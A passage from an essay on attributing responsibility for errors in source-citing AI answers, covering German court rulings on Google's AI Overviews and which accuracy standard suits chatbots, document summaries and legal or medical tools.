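1. Did another retrieved page give a different date? If so, the model had the evidence of a conflict and either chose badly or failed to mention it.
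2. If not, could a reasonable search have found a better page? If so, the fault lies with the search system.
3. If not, the error belongs to the source, and any careful person with the same access would probably have repeated it.

Suppose the eight faithful errors divide into three, three and two. The developer could then have prevented six of them, so "the source was wrong" is a weak excuse for most of them. The company that publishes the answer chose the model and the search system, and it is the only one of the four parties that the user dealt with. It is therefore reasonable to hold that company responsible for all eight errors, even if it caused none of them directly.

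On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich issued an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results (LG München I, 2026). When people searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the summary began by confirming the suspicion. It linked the house and one of its subsidiaries with unrelated companies and accused them of luring customers into subscriptions. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that didn't mention either publisher.

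The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because the summary had its own wording and structure and, above all, contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The publishers couldn't sue the linked sites because they had never made the claims.

Google argued that sensible users know they should check the links. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a speaker is still liable for a statement that others could disprove by further research. It compared the summary with a newspaper's front page, which people read without turning to the article inside. It added that the feature would be far less useful if everyone had to check every link. In a statement quoted by The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify."

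The Munich case concerned inventions, in the sense used above, so it doesn't decide who is liable for a faithful error. Under the court's reasoning, a summary's own wording would count against Google even when the summary repeats a false accusation from a real page. But the victim could then sue the page's publisher, which would count in Google's favor. The court also expected Google to compare the summary with the pages behind it. This is a support check, which would catch an invention but miss a faithful error.

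The Munich case gives one hint that a source might not be enough of a defence. Google pointed to negative customer reviews of the publishers, but according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court found that the reviews complained about service rather than hidden subscriptions, and that review sites don't verify what people post. Google had to show that the accusations were true because they damaged the publishers' reputation.

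The law is unsettled even within Germany. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* describes a Berlin court's 1 June ruling in a trademark and unfair competition case. The court regarded Google's AI summaries as a "new search result format" that gathers content from other sites, according to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*. On that view, Google has only the limited liability of an ordinary search engine, which generally has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation.

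Google plans to appeal against the Munich ruling and says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, thinks German courts are converging on liability and notes that a similar case from Hamm can go to the Federal Court of Justice. The Berlin decision, which his article doesn't discuss, makes that convergence look less certain.

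### Choosing a standard for a particular use

For a chatbot that answers the general public, truth should be the main standard. Most people won't open the links, and a wrong dose or date does the same harm whatever page it came from. The support rate is also worth publishing, since it shows how much the citations would help a reader who checks them.

A summary of a document that the user supplied should be judged by whether the document supports it. A manager who asks for a summary of a contractor's report on a lighthouse roof wants to know what the contractor wrote, including any mistakes. A system that silently corrected a wrong figure would fail at this task and might hide a mistake the manager needed to see. Ideally, it would report the contractor's figure and mention that another source gives a different one.

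Legal briefs, literature reviews and medical reference tools need the combined standard. A lawyer can't use a correct statement of the law if the cited case doesn't support it, or an accurate quotation from a judgment that a higher court has overruled. The combined rate will look worse than the others, at 25% in the invented set, but it is the share of claims that someone would have to fix before filing the document.

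The invention rate is most useful to developers. If it falls while the number of faithful errors stays the same, the next improvement has to come from choosing better sources. The rate is a poor figure for advertising because it leaves out the 8 false claims that the sources supported and the 14 true claims that they didn't.

A tester who isn't sure how people will use the result can publish the six counts from the table instead of a single rate. The counts fit on one line, and a law firm and a travel website can each use them to calculate the figure they need.
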